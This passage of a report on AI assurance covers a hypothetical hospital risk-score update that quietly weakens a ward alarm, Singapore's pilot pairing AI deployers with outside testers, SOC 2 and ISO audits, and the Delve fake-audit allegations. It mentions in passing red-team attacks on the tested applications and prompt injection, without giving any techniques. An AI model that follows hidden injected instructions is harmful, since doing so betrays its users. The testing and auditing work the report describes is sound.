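| Bed planner | Supports decisions on beds and discharge | The ward alarm's estimate of the chance of deterioration |

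Every system has passed its own assessment and works acceptably by itself. The vendor of the risk score then releases a routine update that recalibrates the score on a larger, more recent group of patients and makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for such updates, so under EU law this one would probably not count as a substantial modification. But the ward alarm's thresholds, which were right for the old score's risk classes, may not be right for the new ones.

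In an invented example, the update cuts the share of surgical patients scored as high-risk from 20% to 12%. Of every 1,000 patients, 80 therefore move to the looser alert thresholds, though the ward alarm itself has not changed. If the alarm sounds at a pulse of 110 for high-risk patients and 130 for everyone else, a patient among the 80 whose pulse climbs to 120 would have had a visit from a nurse before the update but would not set off the alarm after it.

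The new score may be right that these patients are at lower risk than the old one suggested. They could still be at higher risk than the people the looser thresholds were meant for. Suppose 2% of the old lower-risk group deteriorate after surgery, and 10% of the 80 newcomers do:

| Per 1,000 surgical patients | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk class, tighter thresholds | 200 | 120 |
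| Lower-risk class, looser thresholds | 800 | 880 |
| Deteriorations in the lower-risk class | 16 (2.0%) | 24 (2.7%) |

After the update, the alarm would react later for eight patients who deteriorate. Staff might well see the change as an improvement, because the risk score is more accurate and the ward is quieter.

Watching outcomes would not reveal the problem quickly. In a hospital that operates on 1,000 people a year, the 880 lower-risk patients might have 24 deteriorations instead of the 18 or so expected at the old rate, and that difference could easily be ordinary variation. The change in the risk classes would show up much sooner, provided someone was counting the patients in each class. Among the next 200 patients, the score would put about 24 in the high-risk class instead of 40, and chance alone would produce a drop that large well under 1% of the time.

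Schnurr's case is hypothetical, but hospitals have had faults in the connections between systems. Oskrochi and colleagues list England's national breast screening system, in which incompatible systems and a failed safeguard affected 122,000 women over nine years. They also describe errors in how one supplier's software mapped medical codes for QRISK2, a risk calculator, which gave wrong risk scores to at least 260,000 people. It took seven years for anyone to discover or act on the fault. Neither system was a modern AI product, and Oskrochi and colleagues do not attribute either fault to an update. But the cases show how long such a fault can last when each part appears to work.

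### Measuring what passes down a chain

Experiments on how one company's model affects another's are still rare. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) reports two, neither in hospitals.

One concerned explanations. A company at the end of a chain may have to explain a decision that depends partly on other companies' models. Working out the explanation directly can take hundreds or thousands of queries to those models, which is expensive, so the company may instead combine its own explanation with the ones its suppliers provide. Each explanation is an estimate of how small changes in the input would alter the output, and each contains some error. For a simple chain of *d* models, Hopkins and colleagues proved a limit on the expected squared error of the combined explanation:

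error at the end ≤ C^(d − 1) × error at the start + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d − 2))

C and K are constants that depend on the models and on how imprecise the explanations are. If C were 2 and the chain had four models, the initial error could grow eightfold, with up to seven times K added. If C were below 1, the initial error would shrink.

They then simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data and compared the combined explanations with ones computed from the whole system. The two differed more as chains became longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. People who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision. In Schnurr's hospital, a doctor who asked why the ward alarm had not sounded might get an answer combined in this way from two vendors' explanations.

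The other experiment tested whether a supplier's design choices limit its customers. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds without relying on the background, which stood in for a sensitive attribute such as race. They trained base models under fairness constraints of different strengths, then retrained only the last layer of each, as a customer might. The stronger the constraint on the base model, the more accuracy the customer's model lost for a given level of fairness. The supplier's choice of constraint affected this trade-off more than the customer's choice. A customer could undo the supplier's version of fairness, but then did worse on its other aims.

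Results from pictures of birds may not apply to surgical patients, and a customer who retrained the whole model might have more freedom. Neither experiment measured what happens when a supplier updates a model that others already depend on. Hopkins and colleagues argue that such an update can break downstream products and that the makers of those products may be unable to reverse its effects, but they base this on reasoning rather than measurement. How often this happens in hospitals is unknown.

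They also point out that the maker of a component generally knows its direct suppliers but may know nothing about those suppliers' own suppliers. For example, the bed planner's vendor could know that its product depends on the ward alarm without ever having heard of the surgical risk score.

### Who could have caught the change

Only the vendor of the risk score was certain to know about the update in advance. It had both versions, so it could have told every customer what share of patients would change class. But it may not have known that another company's alarm used those classes, and the update was a success by the vendor's own tests.

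The ward alarm's vendor knew what mix of patients it had tested its thresholds on, so it could have built in a check that warned the hospital when the mix changed. It seems reasonable to expect such a check in any product that takes another model's output as its input. The check would work even if nobody announced the update, but it would not show the vendor whether the thresholds were still safe.

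Only the hospital knew that all four systems were connected. DCB0160 makes it responsible for assessing the risks of an update, so in England its safety officer would have been the natural person to check what else used the score. But the safety case for the risk score would have shown a more accurate product, and the one for the ward alarm would have shown no change. The hazard belongs in a file about the connection between the two. The focus groups on the English standards identified interactions between systems as a gap. A regulator that checked each product would have had the same difficulty finding the hazard.

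### The cost of testing the systems together

The most direct remedy is a joint re-test. Before the update goes live, the hospital runs past patients' records through the old and new risk scores, feeds both sets of results into the ward alarm, and compares the alerts. This would have identified the 80 patients immediately. It would also have shown which of them had gone on to deteriorate, and how much later the alarm would have sounded.

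Doing this for every update would overwhelm most hospitals. The median trust in the NHS survey had 49 digital products. If each had four updates a year, and a joint test took a safety officer two days, the tests would take 392 working days a year, or nearly two full-time posts. The update rate and test time are guesses, but many trusts have yet to finish the basic safety cases. Testing only products whose output feeds another clinical system would be far more manageable. On the same assumptions, a trust with three such products would need 24 days a year.

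A smaller check could come first. The vendor runs both versions on a few hundred of the hospital's recent patients and lists everyone whose risk class changes. If the number exceeds a limit the hospital set beforehand, the full joint test follows. The comparison should be patient by patient, because the share in the high-risk class could stay at 20% while 60 people moved out and 60 others moved in. Large organisations, at least, can run two versions side by side. When the four US health systems switched to Epic's new sepsis model, the old one kept calculating scores in the background.

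A small hospital would still have trouble judging the consequences. In 200 past patients, it could easily see that the invented update reclassified about 16, but only one or two of those 16 would have deteriorated, too few to show whether the looser thresholds are safe. Larger hospitals with the same combination of products could find out and share the result. Oskrochi and colleagues recommend that trusts share their DCB0160 assessments, and the four US health systems pooled their sepsis results without exchanging any patient data. The small hospital would then need to confirm only that its own products, versions and settings matched, and that a similar share of its patients changed class. It would still need these checks because cut-offs can differ between hospitals as widely as Michigan's and Emory's did.

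If the result is bad, changing the ward alarm's thresholds might be better than rejecting the update, which may estimate elderly patients' risk more accurately. However, the alarm comes from a different vendor, which would have to revise its own safety case and might reasonably ask why it should pay for the consequences of another company's improvement. Until the two vendors and the hospital agree, the hospital needs a contractual right to keep using the old risk score.

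## Singapore's assurance pilot: pairing deployers with outside testers

Testing how linked hospital systems affect one another takes skills that many hospitals probably lack. Singapore has tried bringing in outside testers for hospitals and other organisations that use AI. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a voluntary pilot that paired organisations running a generative AI application with specialist AI testing firms. The pilot included 17 applications and 16 testing firms. The organisers reported on the pilot in May and opened a continuing programme, which they call a sandbox, in July.

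### How the pairings worked

About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), the organisers' own account. They came from about ten industries, including banking, health care and technology. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them with a limited group of users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and five served customers or the public. The organisers called everyone who brought an application a deployer, but five of these deployers were vendors that planned to supply the product to business customers.

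The tester had to belong to a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, and had to test the application itself, not only the language model inside it. The testing had to be technical, not a check of procedures, which made it almost the reverse of AstraZeneca's audit. The pilot set no common criteria for applications to meet, so most of the work was closer to evaluation than to audit. The organisers did not ask to see the results.

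Some deployers and testers found each other, and the AI Verify Foundation introduced others. It is less clear who paid for the testing. Under the terms in the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), testers in the later programme may seek to charge, particularly if they have already tested something for free. At least some testers in the pilot therefore seem to have worked for free in the hope of paid work later. A tester that hopes to be hired is formally independent but has a reason to avoid embarrassing the deployer. The foundation charges nothing for introductions, and in July 2025 it was working towards covering part of deployers' testing fees.

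Ten testers used their own testing software. Installing it inside a deployer's network was hard to arrange in a few weeks, so they generally needed either a connection to query the application from outside or a copy of its inputs and outputs. At least two deployers let the tester into a staging environment, a copy of the system separate from the live one. Confidentiality, privacy and security restrictions caused difficulty in five of the 17 cases by limiting access to test data, the model's instructions and sometimes the application itself. In four cases, testers could see too little of what happened between the input and the final output.

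Many pairs needed a total of 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours. The pairs spent so much of this time deciding what to test and how to test it that most testers ran only a few hundred test cases.

### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital had used a fine-tuned Claude model to build an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, summarises the findings and uses US guidelines to recommend when to examine the patient again. The hospital was worried about factual errors and recommendations that departed from the guidelines. It also wanted to use the application widely without staff checking every summary, but was unsure whether its automatic scoring method was reliable enough for that.

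The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes the test. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, for which its staff and clinical experts had worked out the correct answers. It also altered its prompt so that the application listed eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, in a format that a script could read. SoftServe, the testing firm, then made these checks:

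- It compared the facts with the experts' facts.
- It compared the recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
- It looked for contradictions among the facts, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a type of polyp) in a patient with none.
- It turned the guidelines into code and checked whether the recommendation followed from them.

Checking the facts separately was useful because the application sometimes got a fact wrong but the recommendation right. This can happen when a patient qualifies for an early re-examination on more than one ground. For example, a summary that miscounts the polyps but records a large one may still give the right date. A test of the recommendation alone would miss this error, and the same miscount could produce the wrong date for a patient whose polyps are all small.

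The organisers recommend testing inside the application when the stakes justify the extra work. It can also help testers attack a system. Advai, for example, refined its attacks on a scam-checking service by studying how the service passed work from one step to the next.

The hospital's accuracy figures are confidential. According to the AI Verify Foundation, extracting the facts one at a time appeared significantly more accurate than extracting them all at once. This finding is hard to interpret because the facts extracted one at a time were also the standard of comparison. The case study suggests quoting the source text beside each fact and giving confidence scores, so that doubtful cases could go to a clinician. Whether the hospital adopted either idea is not public. The only recorded change is the altered prompt, so SoftServe tested a slightly different application from the original.

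A hundred reports is also a small sample for a tool meant to run without routine human checks. If a test of *n* independent cases finds no failures, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3 ÷ n

Even if the test had found no errors in 100 reports, the true error rate could therefore have been as high as about 3%. With 1,000 reports, the number the case study mentions for a future test, that upper limit would fall to 0.3%.

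### An anti-money-laundering assistant, tested without a bank

FinMate, from the vendor Tookitaki, helps a bank's investigators deal with alerts about possible money laundering by summarising each case and answering questions about it. Tookitaki was mainly concerned about factual errors, which could lead to a wrong decision, and misuse by staff, such as looking up another customer's personal details or asking for tips on closing alerts automatically.

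Resaro, the testing firm, had no data from Tookitaki's clients, so it created artificial alerts whose facts it knew. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) lists 400 samples for the summaries: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate faults such as misspelt names and negative ages. Resaro also put 300 questions to the chatbot. For accuracy, it relied mainly on two measures:

precision = correct facts in the summary ÷ all facts in the summary

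recall = correct facts in the summary ÷ all facts that should be there

If an alert contains ten important facts and the summary states eight, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. An investigator needs both to be high, because a summary can be entirely accurate and still omit the most important payment.

Neither firm has published its figures. Resaro, the tester, writes in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that its work helped to catch invented facts and confirm that the controls were "airtight". A test of 300 questions could not establish that. Even if every question had been an attempt at misuse and FinMate had refused them all, about 1% of similar attempts might still succeed. Tookitaki's chief executive adds that the exercise significantly improved the company's testing practices and made the product more resilient,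 but does not describe a specific change. Both companies have something to sell, so their praise is weak evidence.

A bigger problem is that no bank took part. A bank would connect FinMate to its own records, with their gaps and errors, and its investigators would decide how far to rely on the summaries. Resaro found that the same language model could pass or fail a test for invented facts depending on the prompt and the field of use, which is a good reason to test FinMate again at each bank.

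### Deciding what to test, and on what data

At least 15 of the 17 deployers treated inaccuracy or a lack of robustness as a priority risk. Some participants started from a long list of known risks and narrowed it down, while others began with what mattered most to the organisation and its users. The organisers found the first approach more reassuring where regulators were involved. They found the second often faster, though a deployer using it might have to justify its choices later.

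Choosing a measure raised further questions. A "faithful" answer could mean one that the source documents support or merely one that they do not contradict. A general score for a summary's quality might give the number of polyps no more weight than a trivial detail. Averages can also mislead. AIDX, which tested a public health chatbot, graded answers from 1 (full compliance with a harmful request) to 5 (a refusal that steers the user somewhere safer). It cautions in the AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) that a score of 4.9 could conceal critical risks. For example, 1,000 answers would average 4.9 if 975 were graded 5 and the other 25 fully complied with harmful requests.

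Thirteen of the 17 pairings had trouble finding or making suitable test data. Standard benchmarks helped somewhat with general problems such as toxic language, but not with checking answers drawn from a deployer's own documents. Some deployers had historical records, though experts often had to label them first. Others relied on artificial data, which AIDX found often did not resemble what real users type.

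Fairly AI tested an interview-scoring tool from the vendor Mind Interview by giving invented candidates identical answers and varying only their sex and race. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) shows that Fairly AI used New York's impact ratios and, unlike New York, set a pass mark of 0.80. This is a much better use of test data than the random scores in some New York audits. But the pass mark comes from the four-fifths rule, which was designed for real applicants, whose qualifications differ. When every answer is the same, a ratio of 0.85 would pass even though the tool might be scoring people by sex or race. The ratios from the test are not public.

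There was not even agreement on how many tests are enough. It takes roughly 92,000 prompts to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In a guest article in the organisers' report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 are enough, but that many would catch the failure only about 63% of the time.

### Using one model to grade another

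Testers used a language model to grade the application's answers in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the organisers give both figures). There can be tens of thousands of answers, too many for experts to read, and simple rules do not work for judging whether a reply is tactful or a translation reads well. But the grading model also makes mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and the model catches eight of them but also flags 3% of the harmless ones, about 30 of the 38 answers it flags will be harmless.

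The organisers therefore advise testers to have experts grade a sample and compare the results, and to keep checking after launch. A partner at the accounting firm PwC adds that a grading model from the same family as the model it grades might be biased, though PwC had not seen this happen. A tester may not need a grading model if an answer can be broken down into facts, and SoftServe used ordinary scripts to make its comparisons for the hospital.

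### The sandbox since July 2025

In the sandbox, deployers and testers choose each other through commercial discussions and publish a case study, but the test results stay confidential. Regulators may observe only if the participants agree, and nobody certifies the product. Each application must also add to what the organisers know, so the sandbox is not meant to be a representative sample.

By May 2026 the total had reached 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That appears to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13 pairings. The programme's web page, the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, still showed 30 at the start of December. Changi General Hospital and two other deployers from the pilot had returned, each with a different tester, presumably because they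 found the first exercise useful or at least good for publicity.

*SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, one of the AI Verify Foundation's new case studies, covers a product much like the recruitment tool described at the start. The vendor, impress.ai, uses Claude models to score résumés and to interview candidates by chat without a person involved. Asenion, a firm that includes the former Fairly AI, calculated New York's impact ratios on artificial résumés, then on a set that matched Singapore's population. It also attacked the product, and rated a risk as high if even one attack succeeded. Otherwise it continued until it was 95% confident that no more than 1% of attacks would work, which takes about 300 failed attempts.

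The ratios are again missing, and no employer took part, so the test could not show what recruiters do with the scores. The test did lead the whole of impress.ai to take AI training based on Asenion's materials, and the company's product plans now describe the risks of certain features. These changes are useful, but they make Asenion less of an outsider if it later has to judge the results. The vendor also publicised its participation in *Savos Featured in AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Case Studies* (2026).

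A medical school's case study gives more detail about the product itself. Nanyang Technological University uses a voicebot that plays a patient so that students can practise interviews. In the AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*, the testing firm Knovel Engineering reports that the school fixed faults after a first round of testing and that Knovel then tested again. The voicebot had become better at resisting attempts to override its instructions, but its handling of English and Chinese had become less stable, which a recheck of only the original faults would have missed.

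Pilot participants had asked for common standards and for accreditation of testers, and Singapore is working on both. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard for methods of testing generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). In May the government announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, due to start by the third quarter (EDB, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). Accreditation should help buyers find a competent tester, but they won't learn from it whether a particular product passed or what passing meant.

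### What testers and deployers needed from each other

Because the participants volunteered and kept their results, the case studies cannot show how reliable such applications usually are. They are more useful for learning about the practical side of testing, where the parties have less reason to make themselves look good.

| Application | Deployer's or vendor's time | Tester's time | Main test material |
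|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy summaries | About 30 hours, including the tester's | Included in the 30 hours | About 100 past reports with experts' answers |
| FinMate | About 30 hours | About 120 hours | 400 artificial samples and 300 questions |
| Public health chatbot | Not published | About 17 days | About 500 benchmark cases and 700 artificial attacks |
| SAVOS | About 100 hours | About 120 hours | Artificial résumés and attacks |
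| Patient voicebot | About one week | 30 days | 29 questions in three tones of voice, plus attacks |

The hospital's test was the quickest, probably because the hospital already had real reports and people who could supply the right answers. The 30 hours may not include all the time experts spent on those answers. SoftServe still found it hard to get busy clinicians to label more cases whenever the prompt improved. An outside tester who writes the scripts still needs clinicians to decide which mistakes would harm a patient.

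Computing was cheap by comparison, at about 290 Singapore dollars for FinMate, with some free use of language models, and about 220 US dollars for the health chatbot. Connecting to the systems being tested took much more effort. The interviewing feature in SAVOS had no testing interface and could be reached only through an ordinary login, so both firms had to write extra code. Configuration and connection took about 70 of their 220 hours. Resaro likewise needed better documentation and logs from Tookitaki before it could design meaningful tests. A buyer could ask for a testing interface, documentation and logs in the contract, before the vendor has finished building the product.

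Asenion and impress.ai intend to reuse their set-up for continuing tests, and they recommend testing any new model before it goes live. Reusing the set-up should make later rounds cost much less than the first, as long as the vendor controls when the model changes or learns of the change in time to test.

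## Cloud service reports: how one auditor relies on another's work

Each test in Singapore examined one application, and its results stayed with the participants. A company that stores data for thousands of businesses can't arrange a private test for every customer. Information security firms therefore produce reports that many customers can share. One auditor examines the supplier, and the customers and their own auditors read the findings. A well-known example is SOC 2, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced in 2011, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. Both a vendor of AI products and the developer of the model it uses can have SOC 2 reports, so some assurance already passes along AI value chains. Most of it concerns the security of the service, not the quality of the model's answers.

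### What a SOC 2 report contains

A supplier of online software hires an independent accounting firm to examine and report on its controls, the safeguards and routines that protect its service. Buyers often ask for the report before they sign a contract, as Pierce explains in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (2026).

The auditor applies the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories. Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, a guide from an audit firm, explains that security is normally compulsory, and that a supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, so it is the most relevant to whether a recruitment tool scores applicants correctly. But cloud companies most often choose security, availability and confidentiality. A vendor could get a spotless report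 on those three categories even if its tool miscounts applicants' years of experience.

In the report, the supplier describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor tests the controls, records the results and gives an opinion. Suppliers choose their own controls to meet the criteria, so two favourable opinions can cover rather different safeguards. A buyer therefore needs to read the list of controls as well as the opinion.

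A type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Suppose a vendor has a rule that it closes employees' accounts within a day of their leaving. For a type 1 report, the auditor would check that the rule was suitable and existed on, say, 30 June. For a type 2 report, the auditor might also pick 25 people who left between January and June and look up when their accounts closed. Type 2 is much better evidence, since a firm can write a good rule the week before the audit.

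SOC 2 reports are not public, usually because they contain details of the supplier's defences. The supplier may share them with customers, prospective customers and business partners.

### Reading another auditor's report

Accountants have a related report, SOC 1, for services that affect a company's accounts. If a company outsources its payroll, its auditor can use a SOC 1 report on the payroll firm instead of repeating the tests. Open Exam Prep's *Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for auditors, lists what the auditor still has to check, including whether the tests found exceptions that matter, how the report treats subcontractors, and whether the customer carried out its own controls.

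The auditor also has to check which dates the report covers. If it covers January to September and the company's financial year ends in December, three months are missing. The supplier may offer a letter about those months, but according to the guide, such a letter is not audit evidence and is generally insufficient alone. The gap is more serious for AI because a developer could replace its model in October, and a sound report on the first nine months would then describe a model that customers no longer use.

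The Journal of Accountancy points out that relying on the report doesn't transfer responsibility for the risk to the supplier or its auditor. KPMG (2025), one of the largest accounting firms, says auditors are increasingly refusing to rely on SOC 1 reports because of their poor quality. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in warning about bad ones, but when one auditor relies on another, somebody does need to reject bad work.

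### Including a subcontractor or leaving it out

A vendor may rent its servers from a cloud company and send its requests to another firm's language model. Auditors call each of these subcontractors a subservice organisation, and the vendor can treat it in one of two ways.

Under the inclusive method, the vendor's description covers the subcontractor's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that the auditor's opinion then covers both organisations. Under the carve-out method, the vendor leaves the subcontractor's controls out of the audit but must disclose this. According to the accounting firm Schneider Downs, the description must still state what the subcontractor does and what types of controls it is expected to have.

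The inclusive method gives the reader more information, but it requires the subcontractor to give its customer's auditor access. A small vendor is unlikely to get that access from a large model developer, which would face the same request from thousands of other customers. So for most AI products, carving out the developer is probably the only practical choice.

A vendor that carves a subcontractor out of its report must still check the subcontractor's controls. Scytale, a compliance software company, says that a vendor using Amazon's cloud service, AWS, for example, should regularly obtain AWS's SOC 2 report, review the controls in it and confirm that they suit the vendor's needs. This review becomes one of the vendor's own controls, so its auditor can ask for proof of the review. Schellman, an audit firm, suggests asking whether the subcontractor's auditor gave an unqualified opinion, whether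 any exceptions affect the vendor's service, and whether the vendor is performing the controls that the subcontractor expects of it.

Under this arrangement, an employer reads the vendor's report, the vendor reads the developer's, and the developer reads its cloud host's. The weakness is that the employer may never see the developer's report, because it is not the developer's customer. It has to trust that the vendor read the report properly, and the vendor's auditor is likely to confirm only that the vendor reviewed it.

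### Controls left to the customer

Some controls work only if the customer also does its part. A payroll firm may calculate wages correctly and still pay the wrong people unless the employer approves changes to the staff list and reviews the payroll before it goes out. Auditors call these customer tasks complementary user entity controls, and suppliers have to list them whichever method they use for subcontractors. Secureframe, a compliance software company, gives the simpler example of customers having to remove access for former employees.

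In the English NHS, manufacturers likewise transfer some risk controls to hospitals. In both systems, the list of controls is useful because it shows the customer exactly what nobody else will do. But a supplier can also use it to shift its own problems onto customers. The supplier's auditor does not visit customers to check that they perform these controls, so an employer that files the report without reading it may have a serious gap that no auditor notices.

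### A recruitment tool that calls another firm's model

Suppose that a vendor's recruitment tool sends each résumé to a developer's model through a paid interface, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. Both companies have type 2 reports, and the vendor has carved out the developer. In this invented example, their controls might divide as follows:

| Control | Who performs it | Which report covers it |
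|---|---|---|
| Limit which of the developer's staff can reach the servers that process résumés | Developer | Developer's |
| Delete résumé text from those servers after the agreed period | Developer | Developer's |
| Keep the password for the interface secret | Vendor | Vendor's; the developer's report lists it as a customer control |
| Test and approve changes to the instructions the tool sends to the model | Vendor | Vendor's |
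| Close the accounts of recruiters who leave | Employer | Neither; the vendor's report lists it as a customer control |
| Use the tool only for the kinds of job the vendor has tested | Employer | Neither; the vendor's report lists it as a customer control |
| Re-test scores for bias after the developer updates the model | Nobody | Neither |

The last control is missing even though everybody has followed their own rules. The developer ran general tests on the new model before releasing it, but didn't test it with this vendor's instructions. The vendor tests changes to its own software, but it hasn't made any. The employer may not know that the tool uses an outside model. The tool could start giving women lower scores the morning after both auditors found no exceptions. The hospital's ward alarm failed in much the same way, after an update to a risk score supplied by another company.

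A SOC 2 report could easily include the missing control. The vendor could commit to running 500 pairs of matched résumés through the tool before it accepts any new model version, and to rejecting the version if the average scores differ by more than a stated amount. It would list 30 days' notice of new versions as a control it expects from the developer. An auditor preparing a type 2 report could then compare the developer's release dates with the vendor's test records. If the developer had released four versions and the vendor had tested only three, the auditor would report an exception.

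That would be useful evidence about the vendor's procedure, but it would not show whether 500 pairs were enough or whether the permitted difference was sensible, so an employer would want to see both figures.

### Why model behaviour is harder to vouch for

Much of the SOC 2 system could carry over to AI. An AI audit report would be better than the documents that New York employers post if it had a stated boundary, dated tests, and lists of what the auditor left out and what the customer must do. Procedures for data access, notice of updates and re-testing also suit this kind of audit.

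Test results are harder to pass on. An auditor checking 25 closed accounts can draw them at random from a complete list of leavers. If all 25 were closed on time, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 11% of leavers' accounts missed the deadline. That limit is loose, but it applies to the people the customer cares about. There is no comparable list of the résumés a model will process at other companies. A developer could test the model on 100,000 résumés and still learn little about how it performs for a vendor that uses different instructions and a different scoring scale, or for applicants whose résumés are very different from those tested.

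Many security controls also protect every customer in roughly the same way. A locked server room protects a bank's data and a recruitment firm's data alike. A finding that a model is unbiased doesn't carry over between vendors in this way because, as the hiring experiments showed, bias depends partly on how each vendor sets up the model. A vendor can reasonably rely on the developer's report for data deletion, but it needs to test the scores for bias itself. Security depends on context too, though far less than bias does. A customer can configure a safe service badly, which is why customer controls exist.

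Frequent model releases cause another difficulty, because a report covering a year would probably span several of them. An auditor could give one opinion on how the developer approved them all, but would have to state which version each test result applies to.

The AICPA is revising its criteria, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. The AICPA is also consulting on how suppliers should describe their systems. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast announcement, says the new criteria should include more on AI, and lists data quality, model reliability and bias among the risks that auditors may need to consider. Requiring suppliers to name the model and explain how they handle new versions would help with the missing control in the table, but it is not yet known whether the final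 criteria will do so.

### Certificates for managing AI

A vendor may also offer its customers a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. ISO (2025) defines an AI management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for providing, developing or using AI, and the processes for achieving them. It covers matters such as risk, data quality, security and how the organisation checks its algorithms. An outside certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate.

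The certificate is evidence of how an organisation manages its AI, but it doesn't show that a particular system works well. A vendor might test its recruitment tool every quarter, record the results, report them to a manager and keep a plan for improvements. Its latest test might show that women advance at 70% of the rate of men, and the plan might give the engineers six months to fix this. An auditor could find that the management system is working as intended, because it detected a problem and assigned it to somebody. But anyone who applies during those six months still faces the biased tool. A firm with no certificate could also have an excellent tool. AstraZeneca's audit of its own processes had the same limit.

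A management certificate can still be useful because, unlike a single good test result, it gives a buyer some reason to think that a vendor has people and procedures for dealing with faults. The buyer should check that the certificate covers the part of the company that makes the product. ISO treats the product separately. Under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier can assess an AI product and use the management certificate as part of the evidence, to avoid repeating tests.

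ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to an older standard for certifiers of any management system, and covers conflicts of interest, the knowledge auditors need, how long an audit should take, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. Its final draft uses the number of people involved in developing and running AI to calculate audit time, with adjustments for other factors. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, explains that certifiers need specific competence criteria because this is a new market. Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, can also use the standard, which should help fill the UK's gap in accredited AI certification. More competent certifiers make the certificate a more reliable guide to management, but it is still not a guide to the product.

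According to Schellman, UiPath, which sells AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when customers asked for more information about how the agents behaved in practice. UiPath then obtained a second certificate, AIUC-1, from a scheme that includes technical tests of the product. Schellman sells AIUC-1 audits, so its account is also advertising, but the customers' request is easy to believe.

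AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed start-up. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls, including ones against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA announced a joint certification with the start-up in October 2026. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). It is still in a pilot, and a full launch is expected in early 2027. Testing the product as well is a real improvement on certifying management alone, but a deployer would still have to find out whether the tests used its own settings and the current model.

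### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous former customer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for preparing security audits, of producing fake audit reports for hundreds of clients. DeepDelver had analysed files from a leaked spreadsheet. Delve denies the accusation, and the sources on the dispute report no ruling.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 of which contained the same sentence about security software. Shared wording is weak evidence, because companies that use the same template will describe similar controls in similar words. It is more troubling that all 259 type 2 reports stated that the auditor could not test the deletion of former customers' data because no customer had left during the period. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers, the probability that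 all 259 did so would be about two in a million. All 259 reports also contained the same grammatical mistake in a conclusion about security incidents.

DeepDelver also found draft reports that contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had described its system. If an auditor signed such a draft without doing the work, the report would be worthless as independent evidence, even if the client's security was good.

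Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company does not issue audit reports. It says Delve's software collects evidence and provides a draft, then licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve also says that the auditors supply the templates, that overlap is normal when companies follow the same standards, and that its ready-made documents are only starting points. This could explain why unfinished drafts contained standard text, but it explains less well why, according to DeepDelver, the final reports clients had published matched their drafts apart from the signature.

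Delve later offered customers free repeat audits and removed from its network audit firms that did not meet its standards. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Delve's chief executive apologised, saying the company had grown too fast and "fell short of our own standard". He did not concede that the reports were fake. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, dropped the company, according to The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at MIT.

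The risk extends to the customers of Delve's clients, who may have trusted the reports when deciding where to send personal data. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face legal liability. In a chain of carve-outs, one bad report can also support several later ones, because each auditor who accepts it has less reason to look further.

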